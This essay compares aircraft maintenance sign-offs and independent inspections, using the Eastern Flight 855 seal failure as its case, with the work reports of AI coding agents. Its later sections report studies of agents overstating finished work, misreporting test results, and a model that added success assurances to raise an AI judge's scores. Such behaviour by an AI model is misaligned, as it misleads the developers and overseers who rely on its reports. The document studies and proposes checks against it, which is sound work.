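# Aircraft maintenance sign-offs and independent inspections as a model for AI agent task records

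## How aircraft maintenance work is signed for, inspected and released

Airlines use a system of signatures to keep their aircraft fit to fly. A mechanic follows written instructions and signs for each task. Where a mistake could endanger the flight, a second qualified person inspects the finished work. An authorized person then signs a release, and the aircraft stays on the ground until they do. The American system dates from 1964, and European airlines use a similar one. AI agents now carry out long tasks too, often for people who never watch them work. Would the same system suit these agents, and would it catch their errors?

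An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Its trajectory is the recorded sequence of its messages, tool calls and tool results. The agent's work report is its own account of what it did and found, written for the person or agent that receives the work.

Most of what mechanics and agents do is hard to see afterwards. According to *Air Carrier Maintenance Programs* (2016), the US Federal Aviation Administration's main guidance on the subject, a maintenance action nearly always becomes "intangible or abstract after the fact", and an airline has to write it down to make it tangible again. Once a mechanic has closed a panel, nobody can tell by looking at the aircraft whether the bolts behind it are tight. Someone who receives a reorganised database from an agent has much the same problem. The agent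 leaves a trajectory, a fuller trace than any mechanic leaves, but it may be very long and nobody has signed for any of it.

### The task card and the sign-off

Suppose a mechanic has to replace a cable that moves an aileron, one of the hinged panels on the wings that make an aircraft roll. The mechanic works from a task card, which lists the steps of the job and has a space to sign for each step or group of steps. The steps might be to open the access panel, slacken and remove the old cable, route the new one, set its tension, lock the fittings so that vibration cannot loosen them, move the controls through their full range, and close the panel.

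No US rule specifically requires task cards. The FAA describes them as a best practice that developed over time, and it treats them as part of the airline's maintenance manual, which everyone who works on the aircraft has to follow. A card controls the work because it contains instructions for what to do and how to do it, and once completed, it goes into the airline's records to document the work. It can also include the results of inspections and tests, such as the tension the mechanic measured.

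Because the instruction and the record are on one sheet, a skipped step leaves an empty space that anyone who picks up the card can see. An AI agent usually receives its instructions in one place and writes its work report in another, and it chooses which steps to mention, so an omission leaves no gap. An agent task record would be the counterpart of the completed card, recording the evidence, sign-off and inspection for each step of an agent's job. Some of the evidence could come from an independent record, meaning a record of the agent's actions that comes from a system outside the agent's control, such as a database's own log of the commands it received. Hangars have little like this, so a task card depends on the people who fill it in.

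A sign-off is a named person's signed statement that a step or task is complete and follows the approved instructions. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, defines it in *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Annex II* (2016) as a statement by an "authorised person", someone the maintenance organisation has formally authorised to perform or supervise the task. A sign-off covers one step in the process, so it differs from the release of the aircraft.

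EASA attaches some conditions to sign-offs. People should sign for a task only after completing it. If one signature covers a group of tasks, the critical steps should still be clearly identifiable. When a trainee or temporary worker does the job under supervision, an authorised person should check the work and sign for it. Each condition rules out one way that a genuine signature could be uninformative to the next reader. For example, if a card has a single signature for "replace aileron cable", the reader can't tell whether it covers the locking of the fittings.

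### What goes into the record, and who approves the work

The general US rule on the contents of a maintenance record is section 43.9 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the part of federal law that deals with aviation. The current text is online in the eCFR's *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records*, the eCFR being the government's continuously updated edition of the code. Whoever does the work must enter:

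- a description of the work, or a reference to technical data that the FAA accepts;
- the date of completion;
- the name of the person who did the work, if somebody else approves it;
- if the work is satisfactory, the signature of the person approving it, with the number and kind of that person's certificate.

The last two items record separate acts. One person fits an aileron cable, and the same person or another judges the work satisfactory and signs for it. An investigator can use the name of the person who did the work to find out whom to ask. The signature is, in law, the approval for return to service, but "only for the work performed", so someone who signs for a new aileron cable is not approving the tyres.

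An agent's work report corresponds to the first item on the list, the description of the work, and perhaps the third, the identity of the worker. Even a confidently worded report is not an approval unless someone has given the agent authority to approve its own work.

Section 43.9 does not apply to airlines with their own maintenance programmes, which its paragraph (b) refers to part 121 (the rules for large scheduled carriers) or part 135 (the rules for smaller and on-demand ones). The FAA confirms this, but regards the airlines' own recordkeeping rules as consistent with section 43.9's four-item list. Under section 121.369(c), in the eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, an airline needs a system that preserves and can retrieve a description of the work, the name of the person who did it if that person comes from outside the airline, and the name "or other positive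 identification" of the individual approving it.

This list looks thinner. It contains no completion date or certificate number, and it doesn't always require the name of a mechanic on the airline's own staff, but it does always require the name of the person who approves the work. In practice, task cards record far more than this minimum, but the minimum shows what the people who wrote the rule considered essential.

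Maintenance records tend to go wrong in the description of the work. *Aircraft Return to Service Statements*, from the National Business Aviation Association, which represents operators of company aircraft, collects complaints from experienced maintenance managers. Some entries have the wrong part number, and others are so long that nobody can find the important line. Vague entries are worse, such as "all ADs complied with", where an AD is an airworthiness directive, a mandatory safety instruction for a type of aircraft. A reader of that entry learns that somebody was satisfied but has nothing to check. One of the managers, Joel Felker, keeps the log entry to a short summary that refers to a detailed work order. This also seems a sensible model for an agent's record, because the trajectory would be unreadable as a summary and the work report is useless as evidence.

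### The required inspection in the United States

For most tasks, a mechanic's work and an approving signature are enough. Work on the aileron cable is a candidate for an additional step called a required inspection. Under US airline rules, certain work is designated for this step, and someone other than the person who did the work must inspect it. Airlines also do many other inspections, and the FAA warns them not to confuse the general sense of "inspection" with this specific one.

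The rule came in with a package of reforms in 1964, after accident investigations and official surveillance had exposed weaknesses in some airlines' maintenance programmes. The first guidance, the FAA's *Continuous Airworthiness Program* (1964), suggested that airlines start with the installation and adjustment of flight controls, the installation and repair of major structural parts, the installation of engines and propellers, and the overhaul or calibration of components whose failure would affect safe operation. Airlines could choose how to mark these items on their paperwork, for example with the letters RII (for "required inspection item") or an asterisk.

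Section 121.369(b)(2) sets the legal test for what goes on the list. The airline must designate at least every item of maintenance or alteration in which poor work, or the wrong parts or materials, could cause a failure or malfunction that endangers the aircraft. The test depends on the consequences of an error, not its likelihood, so even a mechanic with thirty years of faultless work is not exempt. The rule therefore offers no support for leaving an AI agent's work unchecked because the agent has a high success rate.

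The FAA then suggests a decision chart for taking some items back off the list. An item drops out if the work takes place off the aircraft, or if the airline may defer repair of the item and fly without it. It also drops out if the airline performs a required test that simulates both the operation of the item and the failures that would affect safe flight. The FAA reasons that such a test can assess whether the system works. This kind of test is a functional check, which operates the repaired system and measures whether it does what it should.

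The phrase about simulating failures limits what a functional check can replace. Moving the ailerons over their full range would expose a cable that jams or is connected the wrong way round. It would probably not expose an unlocked fitting, which works on the ground and loosens after weeks of vibration. An airline would therefore be misreading the chart if it took the cable off its list because it tests the controls afterwards. The exception also has less legal force than it appears to, because section 121.369(b)(2) contains no exception for tests. The exception comes from guidance, which the FAA describes as one acceptable method among others.

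Functional checks should interest people who build agents, since much of what agents produce is software, which is unusually easy to test by running it. As with aircraft, though, a test suite checks only for the failures that its tests exercise.

#### The inspector

Under section 121.371, an inspector must have the appropriate certificate, training and qualifications, be authorised by the airline, and be under the supervision and control of an inspection unit during the inspection. The airline, or the contractor doing the inspections, must keep a current list of authorised inspectors, with their names, job titles and the inspections each may perform, and must tell each inspector in writing the limits of their authority. The central rule, in paragraph (c), is that nobody may perform a required inspection of an item of work they performed themselves. The manual must also contain instructions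 to prevent this.

Having different people do the work and inspect it does little if the same foreman directs both. Section 121.365(c) therefore requires an organisation that performs both required inspections and other maintenance to separate the two functions below the level where one person has overall responsibility for both. The heads of maintenance and inspection may share a boss, but a maintenance supervisor lower down may not run the inspections. In 1964 the FAA described this as a separation of organisations, but by 2016 it was telling airlines that they need not split the organisation as long as they separate the functions.

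#### Acceptance, rejection and buy-back

Inspectors also need criteria to judge the work against, so the airline's manual must contain the procedures, standards and limits for each required inspection and for accepting or rejecting the item. The FAA points out that aircraft manufacturers' manuals do not include these, so airlines have to write their own. For the aileron cable, they could specify an acceptable range of tension and describe a correctly locked fitting. The same provision, section 121.369(b)(5), covers the periodic calibration of precision tools and measuring devices. It makes sense to cover both together, because if the mechanic and inspector both use a tension gauge that reads ten per cent high, the inspection will not catch the error.

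Suppose the inspector finds a fitting unlocked and rejects the work. Once the mechanic has corrected it, the airline's buy-back procedure applies. A buy-back is the reinspection of work that was rejected and then corrected. Without one, the airline could be left with only the mechanic's word that the problem was fixed, when there was most reason to check the work again.

A mechanic's supervisor who thinks an inspector is being too fussy cannot overrule the inspector's decision, even with passengers waiting at the gate. Section 121.369(b)(8) requires the airline to have procedures that prevent anyone from doing so except supervisors within the inspection unit, or a person at the level that has overall responsibility for both inspection and maintenance. The FAA adds that a required inspection deserves the same weight even if it disrupts the flight schedule or comes up at an inconvenient place.

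The protection is limited because the top manager, who is responsible for both inspection and getting aircraft out on time, may still overrule the inspector. The rule moves the conflict of interest up to a level where fewer people have it and where it is harder to hide. I doubt that any organisation could remove it altogether.

The airline must also have procedures to ensure that all required inspections are completed, including those that a shift change interrupts. For twin-engine aircraft on long routes far from a diversion airport, section 121.374(c) restricts one technician from working alone on duplicate systems during the same maintenance visit.

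### The release

The cable is in, the inspector has accepted it and the card is full. The aircraft still may not fly. Release to service is the signed statement, made after the work and its inspections, that the aircraft may fly as far as that work is concerned. For US airlines it takes the form of an "airworthiness release" or an entry in the aircraft's log. Section 121.709, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), gives it four parts. The signer certifies that

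1. the work followed the requirements of the airline's manual;
2. an authorised person inspected every item that required inspection and determined that the work was satisfactory;
3. no known condition exists that would make the aircraft unairworthy;
4. as far as the work performed is concerned, the aircraft is in condition for safe operation.

The signer must be a certificated mechanic or repairman whom the airline has authorised. A repairman may sign only for work that he is employed and certificated to do. The FAA understands that few airlines use a separate release form, and it sees no legal or technical difference between the form and the log entry.

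In the second of the four statements, the signer certifies that someone else with the right authority checked the cable and found it good. Nothing in section 121.709 requires the signer to check it too. The third statement covers only what is known, and the fourth, like the signature in section 43.9, covers only the work performed. A release is therefore largely a judgement about paperwork, and it can be no more reliable than the cards it is based on. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance recording requirements* (2010), section 121.380, requires the airline to keep all the records needed to show that the requirements for the release were met.

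Signers usually do not write out the four statements. The original rule left airlines unsure whether they had to repeat the certification at every release, and the FAA (1965) decided that repeating it could be a burden with little purpose. It allowed a signature alone to stand for all four statements, provided the airline's manual includes a sentence to that effect. This condition was meant to ensure that signers know what their signature means.

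A mechanic who copies out the same four sentences several times a night will soon stop reading them, so the long form may add nothing. But with the short form, the signature's meaning is explained only in a separate manual, and a person in a hurry can sign without considering everything the signature certifies. The problem would be worse with AI agents, where a human approver might face dozens of requests a day and a single "approve" button. If pressing the button certifies four claims, it would help to show them to the approver.

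These American rules are old and stable. An August 2026 copy of the eCFR lists no amendments after 2015 to the sections on required inspections. The release rule was last amended in 2001, and that version still appears in CustomsMobile's *Airworthiness release or aircraft log entry*, a reprint that its publisher checked in February 2026. The FAA still lists *Air Carrier Maintenance Programs* (2016) as active guidance.

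### Critical tasks and independent inspection in Europe and the United Kingdom

European law uses nearly the same idea, which it calls a critical maintenance task. This is a task that involves assembling or disturbing a system or part of an aircraft, engine or propeller, and in which an error could directly endanger the flight. Work on the aileron cable qualifies here too. EASA's list of the types of task that a maintenance organisation should review starts with flight controls, goes on to autopilots, engines and propellers, and would have been familiar to an American airline in 1964. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) repeats the list in *AMC2 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*.

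The two systems differ on what must happen next. *EASA Part 145 Performance of Maintenance* (2020), an audit checklist from the training firm Sassofia, reproduces the rule as worded in Regulation (EU) 2015/1536. After maintenance, the organisation must verify that the aircraft is clear of tools and loose parts and that all the panels are back on. After any critical maintenance task, it must apply "an error capturing method". It must also address the risk of multiple errors and of the same error recurring in identical tasks. EASA's guidance suggests doing this partly by not letting one person repeat a job across duplicate systems.

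That rule does not mention a second person. The CAA's *AMC3 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance* defines error-capturing methods as the actions an organisation has defined to detect maintenance errors. The methods should be adequate for the work and for how far it disturbed the system, which sometimes means combining a visual inspection, operational check, functional test and rigging check (a check that the controls are correctly adjusted). Independent inspection is "one possible" method, and the one both regulators describe at length. The binding text leaves the choice open, though an organisation that chose something weaker for a flight control would have to justify it.

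#### Two people and the order in which they sign

An independent inspection is a check of a finished task by a second qualified person. The CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance* defines the two roles, and its wording matches EASA's from 2016. The authorised person performs or supervises the task and assumes full responsibility for completing it according to the maintenance data. The "independent qualified person" then inspects the task and attests that it is satisfactorily complete and that they found no deficiencies.

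In the aileron cable example, the authorised person finishes the job and the independent qualified person inspects it. The identities of both people and the necessary details of the inspection are then recorded on the work card. The authorised person signs off the task or issues the certificate of release to service, the European name for the signed release, only after this record is made.

The person who did the work therefore signs last. If the inspector signed last, the mechanic could start leaving it to the inspector to decide whether the work is good, and the inspector could assume that a signed card meant finished work. In the European order, the authorised person keeps full responsibility throughout but may not sign for the work until a second person has inspected it. The inspector does not release the aircraft, so does not need the authority to do so.

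The organisation should be able to demonstrate that its inspectors have training and experience in the specific inspection. They could be staff entitled to sign off the same critical task, or a similar task on a similar product if they have had practical training in the task being inspected. In some cases the captain of the aircraft may do the inspection, given adequate training and experience.

Under the UK CAA's guidance for work outside an approved maintenance organisation, *AMC2 M.A.402(h) Performance of maintenance*, it is not acceptable for the authorised person to show the independent person how to perform the inspection once the work is finished. An inspector who learns from the authorised person what to look at will look in the same places. An AI model that reviews an agent's work after reading the agent's own summary may be in a similar position. A weakness of the guidance is that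 it leaves the authorised person to assess the independent person's qualifications.

#### What the inspector looks at

The European guidance is more specific than the American rules about the inspection itself. The inspection should ensure correct assembly, locking and "sense of operation", meaning that the control surface moves in the direction the pilot commands. For control systems, the CAA says the inspector should independently examine every part that the mechanic actually disconnected or disturbed, watch the whole system move freely over its full range, and check the tension and clearance of cables. Where control systems affect one another, the inspector should also check their interactions through the full range. If software is part of the task, the inspector should check its version and its compatibility with the aircraft's configuration.

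So the inspection looks for both faults that a functional check would catch and faults that it would miss. The first point covers the unlocked fitting on the aileron cable, and watching the controls move would reveal a cable connected the wrong way round. The guidance also bases the scope of the inspection on what the mechanic disturbed, which may well be more than the card listed. To know what an agent disturbed, a reviewer would need the trajectory or an independent record.

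#### When only one person is there

European and UK guidance allows reinspection when unforeseen circumstances leave no second person to inspect the work, such as when an aircraft breaks down at night at a small airport with one engineer on site. The authorised person who did the task then also performs the inspection, under otherwise the same conditions. An organisation that never assigned a suitable inspector to that station or shift cannot call the absence of one unforeseen. The work card should record the details of the reinspection before the release, so a later reader can tell that one person did both the task and the inspection.

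Section 121.371 gives US airlines no such allowance. The nearest American equivalent, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Maintenance, preventive maintenance, and alterations*, applies to part 135 operators of helicopters and other rotorcraft in remote areas. It relaxes how expert the inspector must be but still requires a second person. With FAA approval, a suitably trained pilot may perform a required inspection if a mechanical interruption made it necessary and no other qualified person is available. The operator must then have the item inspected after each flight until a certificated mechanic other than the one who did the work has inspected it.

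EASA has amended its guidance for maintenance organisations at least twice in 2026. *ED Decision 2026/002/R* (2026) concerns electric, hybrid and other unconventional aircraft, and *ED Decision 2026/005/R* (2026) deals mainly with airworthiness reviews and the reporting of occurrences. Independent inspection is not the stated subject of either.

### The two systems compared

| | US airlines (part 121) | EU and UK maintenance organisations |
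|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | A certificated person on the list of authorised inspectors who did not perform the work | An independent qualified person with training and experience in the specific inspection |
| With what authority | Acts under an inspection unit; only inspection supervisors, or a manager over both functions, may overrule | Attests that the task is complete and free of deficiencies; does not release the aircraft |
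| May another method replace the second person? | No exception in the regulation; FAA guidance removes an item from the list if a suitable required test exists | Yes, if adequate for the work; the same person may also reinspect in unforeseen circumstances |
| What goes on record | Description of the work, identity of the approver, and the records needed to show that required inspections took place | Identities of both people and details of the inspection, before sign-off or release |

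The American rules deal mostly with the inspector's place in the organisation, while the European guidance deals more with what the inspector knows and looks at. An arrangement for AI agents could borrow from either. The choice matters because a reviewer can be independent without knowing enough to judge the work, or know enough but be controlled by whoever wants it finished.

The American and European rules also differ on supervisors. Section 121.371(c), the American rule, bars only the person who performed the item of work from inspecting it. Read literally, it means that a supervisor who directed the mechanic throughout the work could then inspect the result. The European definition of the authorised person covers whoever performs the task or supervises it and takes responsibility for it, so a supervisor in that role cannot also be the independent inspector.

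## Eastern 855 (1983): signatures for seals nobody had checked, and agents that report unfinished work as done

A release is only as reliable as the signatures on its task cards. In May 1983, two mechanics at Eastern Air Lines handed in a completed card with a false signature. Hours later, a jet with 172 people on board lost all three engines over the sea. Neither mechanic seems to have meant to deceive anyone. They believed a colleague had already done the step it covered.

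### The flight

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reconstructed the flight in its *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984). The aircraft, a wide-body Lockheed L-1011 with three engines, left Miami for Nassau at 8.56 in the morning. About twenty minutes later a light warned of low oil pressure in engine 2. The captain had the engine shut down and turned back to Miami, where the weather was better. On the way, the same warning came on for the other two engines, and the oil gauges for all three read zero.

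The crew did not believe the gauges. They told air traffic control that the chance of all three engines having no oil was "almost nil", and they started looking for an electrical fault. The captain later put the odds at one in millions. That reasoning is sound if the engines fail independently, but the same two mechanics had serviced all three the night before.

Engine 3 stopped at 9.28 and engine 1 five minutes later. The aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 while the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a water landing. The crew restarted engine 2 on the third attempt, 22 miles from Miami. They landed with no injuries using only that engine, which had even less oil left than the two that had failed.

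### What the card asked for, and what the mechanics did

Each engine had a master chip detector, a magnetic plug in the oil line that collects metal particles, an early sign of damage inside the engine. Two ring-shaped seals, called O-rings, stop oil from escaping around the plug, and either one is enough. When a mechanic takes the plug out, a valve behind it closes, and putting a plug in opens the valve again. An engine with no detector therefore leaks slowly and can run for about five hours before a warning light comes on. An engine with a detector but no seals leaks much faster, because the detector holds the valve open and oil runs out past it. Engines 1 and 3 ran out of oil in little more than half an hour.

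In 1981, after several of these engines failed in flight, the manufacturer cut the recommended interval between checks of these plugs from 250 flight hours to about 25. Eastern estimated that each of the two mechanics had changed the plugs more than 100 times.

The card for the job, Work Card 7204, required the mechanic to put new O-rings on each detector before installing it, then "motor" the engine (spin it with the starter) and look for leaks. Whoever did a step was supposed to sign for it on finishing it. The NTSB found the card concise and easy to understand, and concluded that the seals would have been in place if the mechanics had followed it.

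At about 1:30 a.m., one of the mechanics went to the cabinet in the foreman's office where he always collected replacement detectors. It was empty, so for the first time he drew three from the stock room. They came in sealed, semi-transparent plastic, each tagged as serviceable. None had O-ring seals on it. He fitted two of them to engines 1 and 3, working by the headlights of his tug. He could not reach the detector and see it at the same time, so he worked by feel, as usual. His colleague fitted the third to engine 2, which needed a lift truck to reach. Neither man looked for the seals. One of them then signed for every step on the card, including the steps for the other man's work.

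Both men told investigators they understood what the card required. But the detectors in the foreman's cabinet had always come with seals on, so the men assumed that the day shift or a technical representative replaced the seals, and they signed for the step without doing it. The NTSB concluded that this had become normal practice. The serviceable tags reinforced the assumption that night. One mechanic explained that when a part needs separate seals, they nearly always come in the same package, so a package with no loose seals suggested that the seals were already on the part.

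On an ordinary night, then, the engine was fine even though the signature was false, which is why the practice could last. The signature recorded what the mechanics believed about somebody else's work, and the card would look the same if that belief stopped being true. Among their superiors, the night general foreman could not name a mechanic who routinely replaced the seals, or say who put them on. The manager of the Miami base thought the day shift did, and the director of line maintenance could only speculate.

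### A leak check too short to find a leak

The card also contained a functional check that should have caught the error. For this check, the mechanics motored each engine for about ten seconds, looked at the detectors and saw no oil.

Eastern's tests after the accident showed that a leak became noticeable only after about twenty seconds. The card had instructed mechanics to motor the engine but did not specify how long. Both mechanics thought ten seconds was plenty, and the general foreman, who expected them to wait until the oil pressure peaked, had no minimum time in mind. The NTSB called the missing time limit a deficiency in the procedure and believed that a better-defined check would have exposed the fault.

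I find this the more worrying of the two entries because the mechanics made it honestly. They did the check and saw no leak. But nobody at Eastern had established how long the oil took to reach the detector, so nobody knew whether the check could reveal a leak. A clean result from such a check makes the next reader more confident without giving them any information about whether there is a leak.

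### Twelve earlier incidents

In the 20 months before Flight 855, Eastern aircraft lost oil 12 times because of badly installed chip detectors or faulty seals. The seals were missing in four cases and worn, damaged or leaking in three. In the other five, the detector itself was missing or badly fitted. Eight of the incidents ended with one engine shut down, and none with more than one.

In its main response, in December 1981, the airline revised the card to require new seals and the leak check, and wrote a special training procedure to go with it. Supervisors posted the procedure on a bulletin board and kept it in binders at the general foreman's desk, but had no system for finding out who had read it. The two mechanics who worked on Flight 855 said they had never read it.

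The incidents continued after the change to the card. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984), a letter to the FAA, counts eight, while the accident report's analysis counts nine. Each time, Eastern's managers decided that the card was adequate and the mechanic was at fault, and they disciplined or retrained him. The FAA's principal inspector for the airline agreed every time. FAA staff made about 500 surveillance inspections of Eastern in the eight months before the accident, but the principal inspector did not know whether any had included watching a mechanic change a chip detector.

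A comparison with three other airlines that flew the same aircraft makes the 1981 response look weak. All four used essentially the same procedure, but only Eastern required new seals at every check. Two of the others had never had to shut down an engine because of a chip detector. Yet Eastern had the most trouble with seals, probably because the stricter wording on its work card changed what mechanics signed for more than it changed the work they did.

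After the accident, Eastern made a different kind of change. Detectors now came with their O-rings in a separate packet attached to the package, so a mechanic who forgot the seals would have them left over. Mechanics also had to motor each engine for between 30 seconds and two minutes. When the NTSB reported ten months later, Eastern had not shut down any more engines because of chip detectors.

If an AI agent has reported unfinished work as done, adding a line such as "always verify your work before reporting it complete" to its instructions may get it to verify its work, but the person who reads its next report will have no better way to tell whether it did. Eastern took roughly this approach in December 1981.

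### The same error on every engine

The false signature explains how one engine could lose its oil. All three could lose it only because the same team had also done the same job the same way on every engine in one night.

Similar errors have happened on other aircraft. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Simultaneous Engine Maintenance Increases Operating Risks* (1999), the consultant Bart Crotty describes a Royal Air Force BAe 146 that took off with the seals missing from the chip detectors on all four engines. One person with no engine training had fitted the detectors in one shift, and nobody had run the required ground checks. As at Eastern, the usual supply of detectors had run out. The article also includes examples from Boeing, among them a 737 that lost oil from both engines because the same cover was missing from each.

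Aviation authorities have since written rules against both faults. EASA allows people to sign for a task only after completing it, which addresses the false signature. For the repeated error, the UK CAA's *AMC 145.A.48(c) Performance of maintenance*, in wording that applied until July 2024, tells organisations not to have one person remove and refit several components of the same type on more than one system of the same aircraft during the same check, if a failure could affect safety. Reinspection is again the fallback in unforeseen circumstances.

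The American rule, section 121.374(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations, is narrower. It covers only long-range flights by twin-engine aircraft, so it would not have covered an L-1011 flying to the Bahamas. An airline may not work on two matching critical systems in the same maintenance visit if bad work could make one fail. If the airline can't avoid doing so, it may use a different technician for each system or, under further conditions, the same technician for both.

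Neither rule would probably have been enough to protect Flight 855. Signing only after completion would have helped little, because the mechanics thought the seals were on and the job was complete. The rule on identical tasks would have stopped one man from servicing both engine 1 and engine 3, but a different mechanic serviced engine 2 and made the same mistake. A third mechanic from that shift, with a detector from the same stock room and the same belief about the day shift, would probably have made it too. Using different people protects against one person's slip or misunderstanding, but does little about a belief they all share.

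Crotty's first recommendation, to avoid servicing all the engines at the same time, would have helped more. If Eastern had changed only one detector that night, the aircraft would have lost one engine, as in the earlier incidents, and landed on the other two. He also recommends that at least one worker who wasn't involved in the job carry out the engine checks on the ground.

The case for staggering is even stronger for AI agents. Three copies of one model with the same instructions may make the same mistakes, like three mechanics from the same shift, and even a different model may share them. If an agent has to make the same change to twelve servers, its operator can let it change one, use that server for a day, and then allow the rest. This works even if nobody has predicted the shared error.

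### False claims in agents' work reports

Coding agents, which write, edit and run software for a developer, make the same kind of entry as the Eastern mechanics. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim in a work report as unfaithful if it is false or if the agent's own records do not support it. By that definition, the claim that the seals were on would have been unfaithful even on nights when it was true, because neither mechanic had looked.

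Two earlier studies had found the problem. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for problems that developers had raised with their agents. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, inaccurate self-reporting was a frequent complaint, and its share grew over time. This method finds only errors that a developer noticed and objected to. In the workshop paper *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani (2026) compared agents' claims to have finished with automatic checks of the outcome in two test environments, tau2-bench and AppWorld, and found false claims of success. This comparison covers only whether the task succeeded, so it misses reports that misdescribe what the agent did on a successful task.

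Yang and colleagues used one sample to identify what kinds of false claims agents make and another to estimate how common they are. Both samples come from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents working on public software projects.

To sort the claims by kind, they started from 1,221 passages that Tang's team had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept those in which the developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected it, which left little doubt about which claim was wrong. They could classify 339 such claims.

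| Kind of unfaithful claim | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", when the agent had updated one form but not the other controls on the page |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | "All clean", based on an output line showing only that a code checker had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A possible cause of silent audio, presented as the established cause |
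| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", when the healthy result belonged to the previous version |

A few claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. The shares cover only false claims that a developer caught and an agent conceded. A missing feature is easier to catch than a wrong explanation, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the false claims that nobody challenged.

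In most of these cases the agent had done real work. One developer wanted changes delivered to a pull request, a proposed set of changes that waits for approval before it joins the main code. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the project's main online repository and reported "Done". But the pull request was linked to the contributor's separate copy of the project, so the push did not update it. The developer found out because the pull request still showed conflicts.

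Another case closely resembles the ten-second leak check. An agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging on start-up, then tested its start-up against a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The user tried it at once, and it hung. The test had not included the services the plugin used in the real program. In 56 of the 339 claims, an agent likewise treated a real edit or a limited check as proof of something further.

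### How common they are

To measure how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues drew 500 other sessions at random and took one work report from each where they could, which left 435 reports within the scope of the study. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool results, and a second verified the labels. They labeled a claim unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or it clearly went beyond the records, so the agent's failure to run a test was not enough on its own.

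The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of them. These figures exclude claims they could not settle, so the true share within the sample could be higher.

It's harder to say how far the result applies elsewhere. The developers in SWE-chat chose to log and publish their sessions, which makes them early adopters. Their projects are also public, and company code may produce a different rate. Sessions whose results the developer threw away may be missing from the collection. The researchers present the 37% as a description of their sample and decline to extend it even to the rest of SWE-chat.

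After a developer challenged a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. These figures don't include the time developers spent reading and thinking, or any damage done before they noticed the claim was false.

Tang's team suspect that agents overstate their work because training rewards working code and answers that sound finished, which are easier to measure than honest reporting. Yang and colleagues cite a related case from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), in which a model trained to predict the results of tool calls began adding assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from an AI judge rose, although the predictions became no more accurate. This makes the suspicion plausible, but nobody has yet shown that such rewards cause the false claims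 in SWE-chat.

### Finding the false claims automatically

A mechanic's inspector had no recording of the night's work to compare with the card. An agent's trajectory provides such a record, and Yang and colleagues built a tool called FaithDetector to compare it with the agent's work report. The tool runs on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. It takes a report and the trajectory up to that point, picks out the checkable claims, and compares each with the records. The four categories guide what it looks for. It returns a verdict on each claim with the supporting or contradicting evidence.

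The researchers compared it with a simpler method, in which they gave the same model the same material and an open-ended request to find any unfaithful claims in the report. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims they could label as faithful or unfaithful.

| | FaithDetector | Open request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

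These rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 60 of them, and the open request missed about 195. FaithDetector also raised fewer false alarms, roughly 40 compared with 80.

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught the difference, while the open request turned up nothing clearly wrong. FaithDetector could also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not checked afterwards, although the command normally creates that file and it had not been there before.

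Both methods used the same model, so the procedure made the difference. An inspector with a list of points to examine has a similar advantage over one asked whether the work looks all right. The study does not show which part of the procedure helped, since FaithDetector used both the categories and a claim-by-claim method. The same team devised the categories, built the tool and labelled the test claims, and they acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the tool. Independent labels could well give a lower figure.

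Even at 87%, the tool misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, which is too many if the claim is that a security fix is live. Yang and colleagues recommend using it to help a human reviewer, who still makes the decision.

### What an agent's sign-off is worth

About four in five of the agents' claims in the sample held up, and a report that lists what the agent did is a useful guide to a trajectory too long to read. If a step is easy to undo and little depends on it, the agent's word may be enough. But the false claims appear among true ones, often beside real tests and edits, and readers can't tell them apart by how confident they sound. For any step that matters, the sign-off should count as a claim that somebody still has to check, and the step should stay open until the evidence is in the record.

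Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of completion should come with four things, which would suit each entry in an agent task record:

- the exact thing it concerns, such as the file, version, branch or server;
- the record that supports it, meaning the output itself and not the agent's verdict on the output;
- the conditions under which the agent checked it;
- whatever remains unchecked.

The supporting output should come from an independent record wherever one exists. The Eastern case suggests a fifth item, a reason to believe that the check would have failed if the work had been bad. For software, this often takes little work. The agent can first run its new test on the old, broken version and record that it fails. If the plugin's test had passed on the version known to hang, that result would have shown it was the wrong test.

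The last of the four items is the easiest to neglect. If the people who score agents penalise only false claims, an agent can do well by claiming very little. One agent reported adding an explanatory pop-up in seven places on a site but had missed one, a button on a chart. Withdrawing the whole claim would have been safe but unhelpful. With a separate entry for each place, the entry for the button could stay open while the other six stood. Yang and colleagues leave others to test whether records in this form would lead people to make better decisions.

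The agent would only have needed to show that the pull request pointed to its new commit, the saved version of its changes. After the developer objected, the agent found the right copy of the project, pushed the work there and ran that check. If the entry had required this check from the start, the agent could not have truthfully filled it in before the work reached the pull request.

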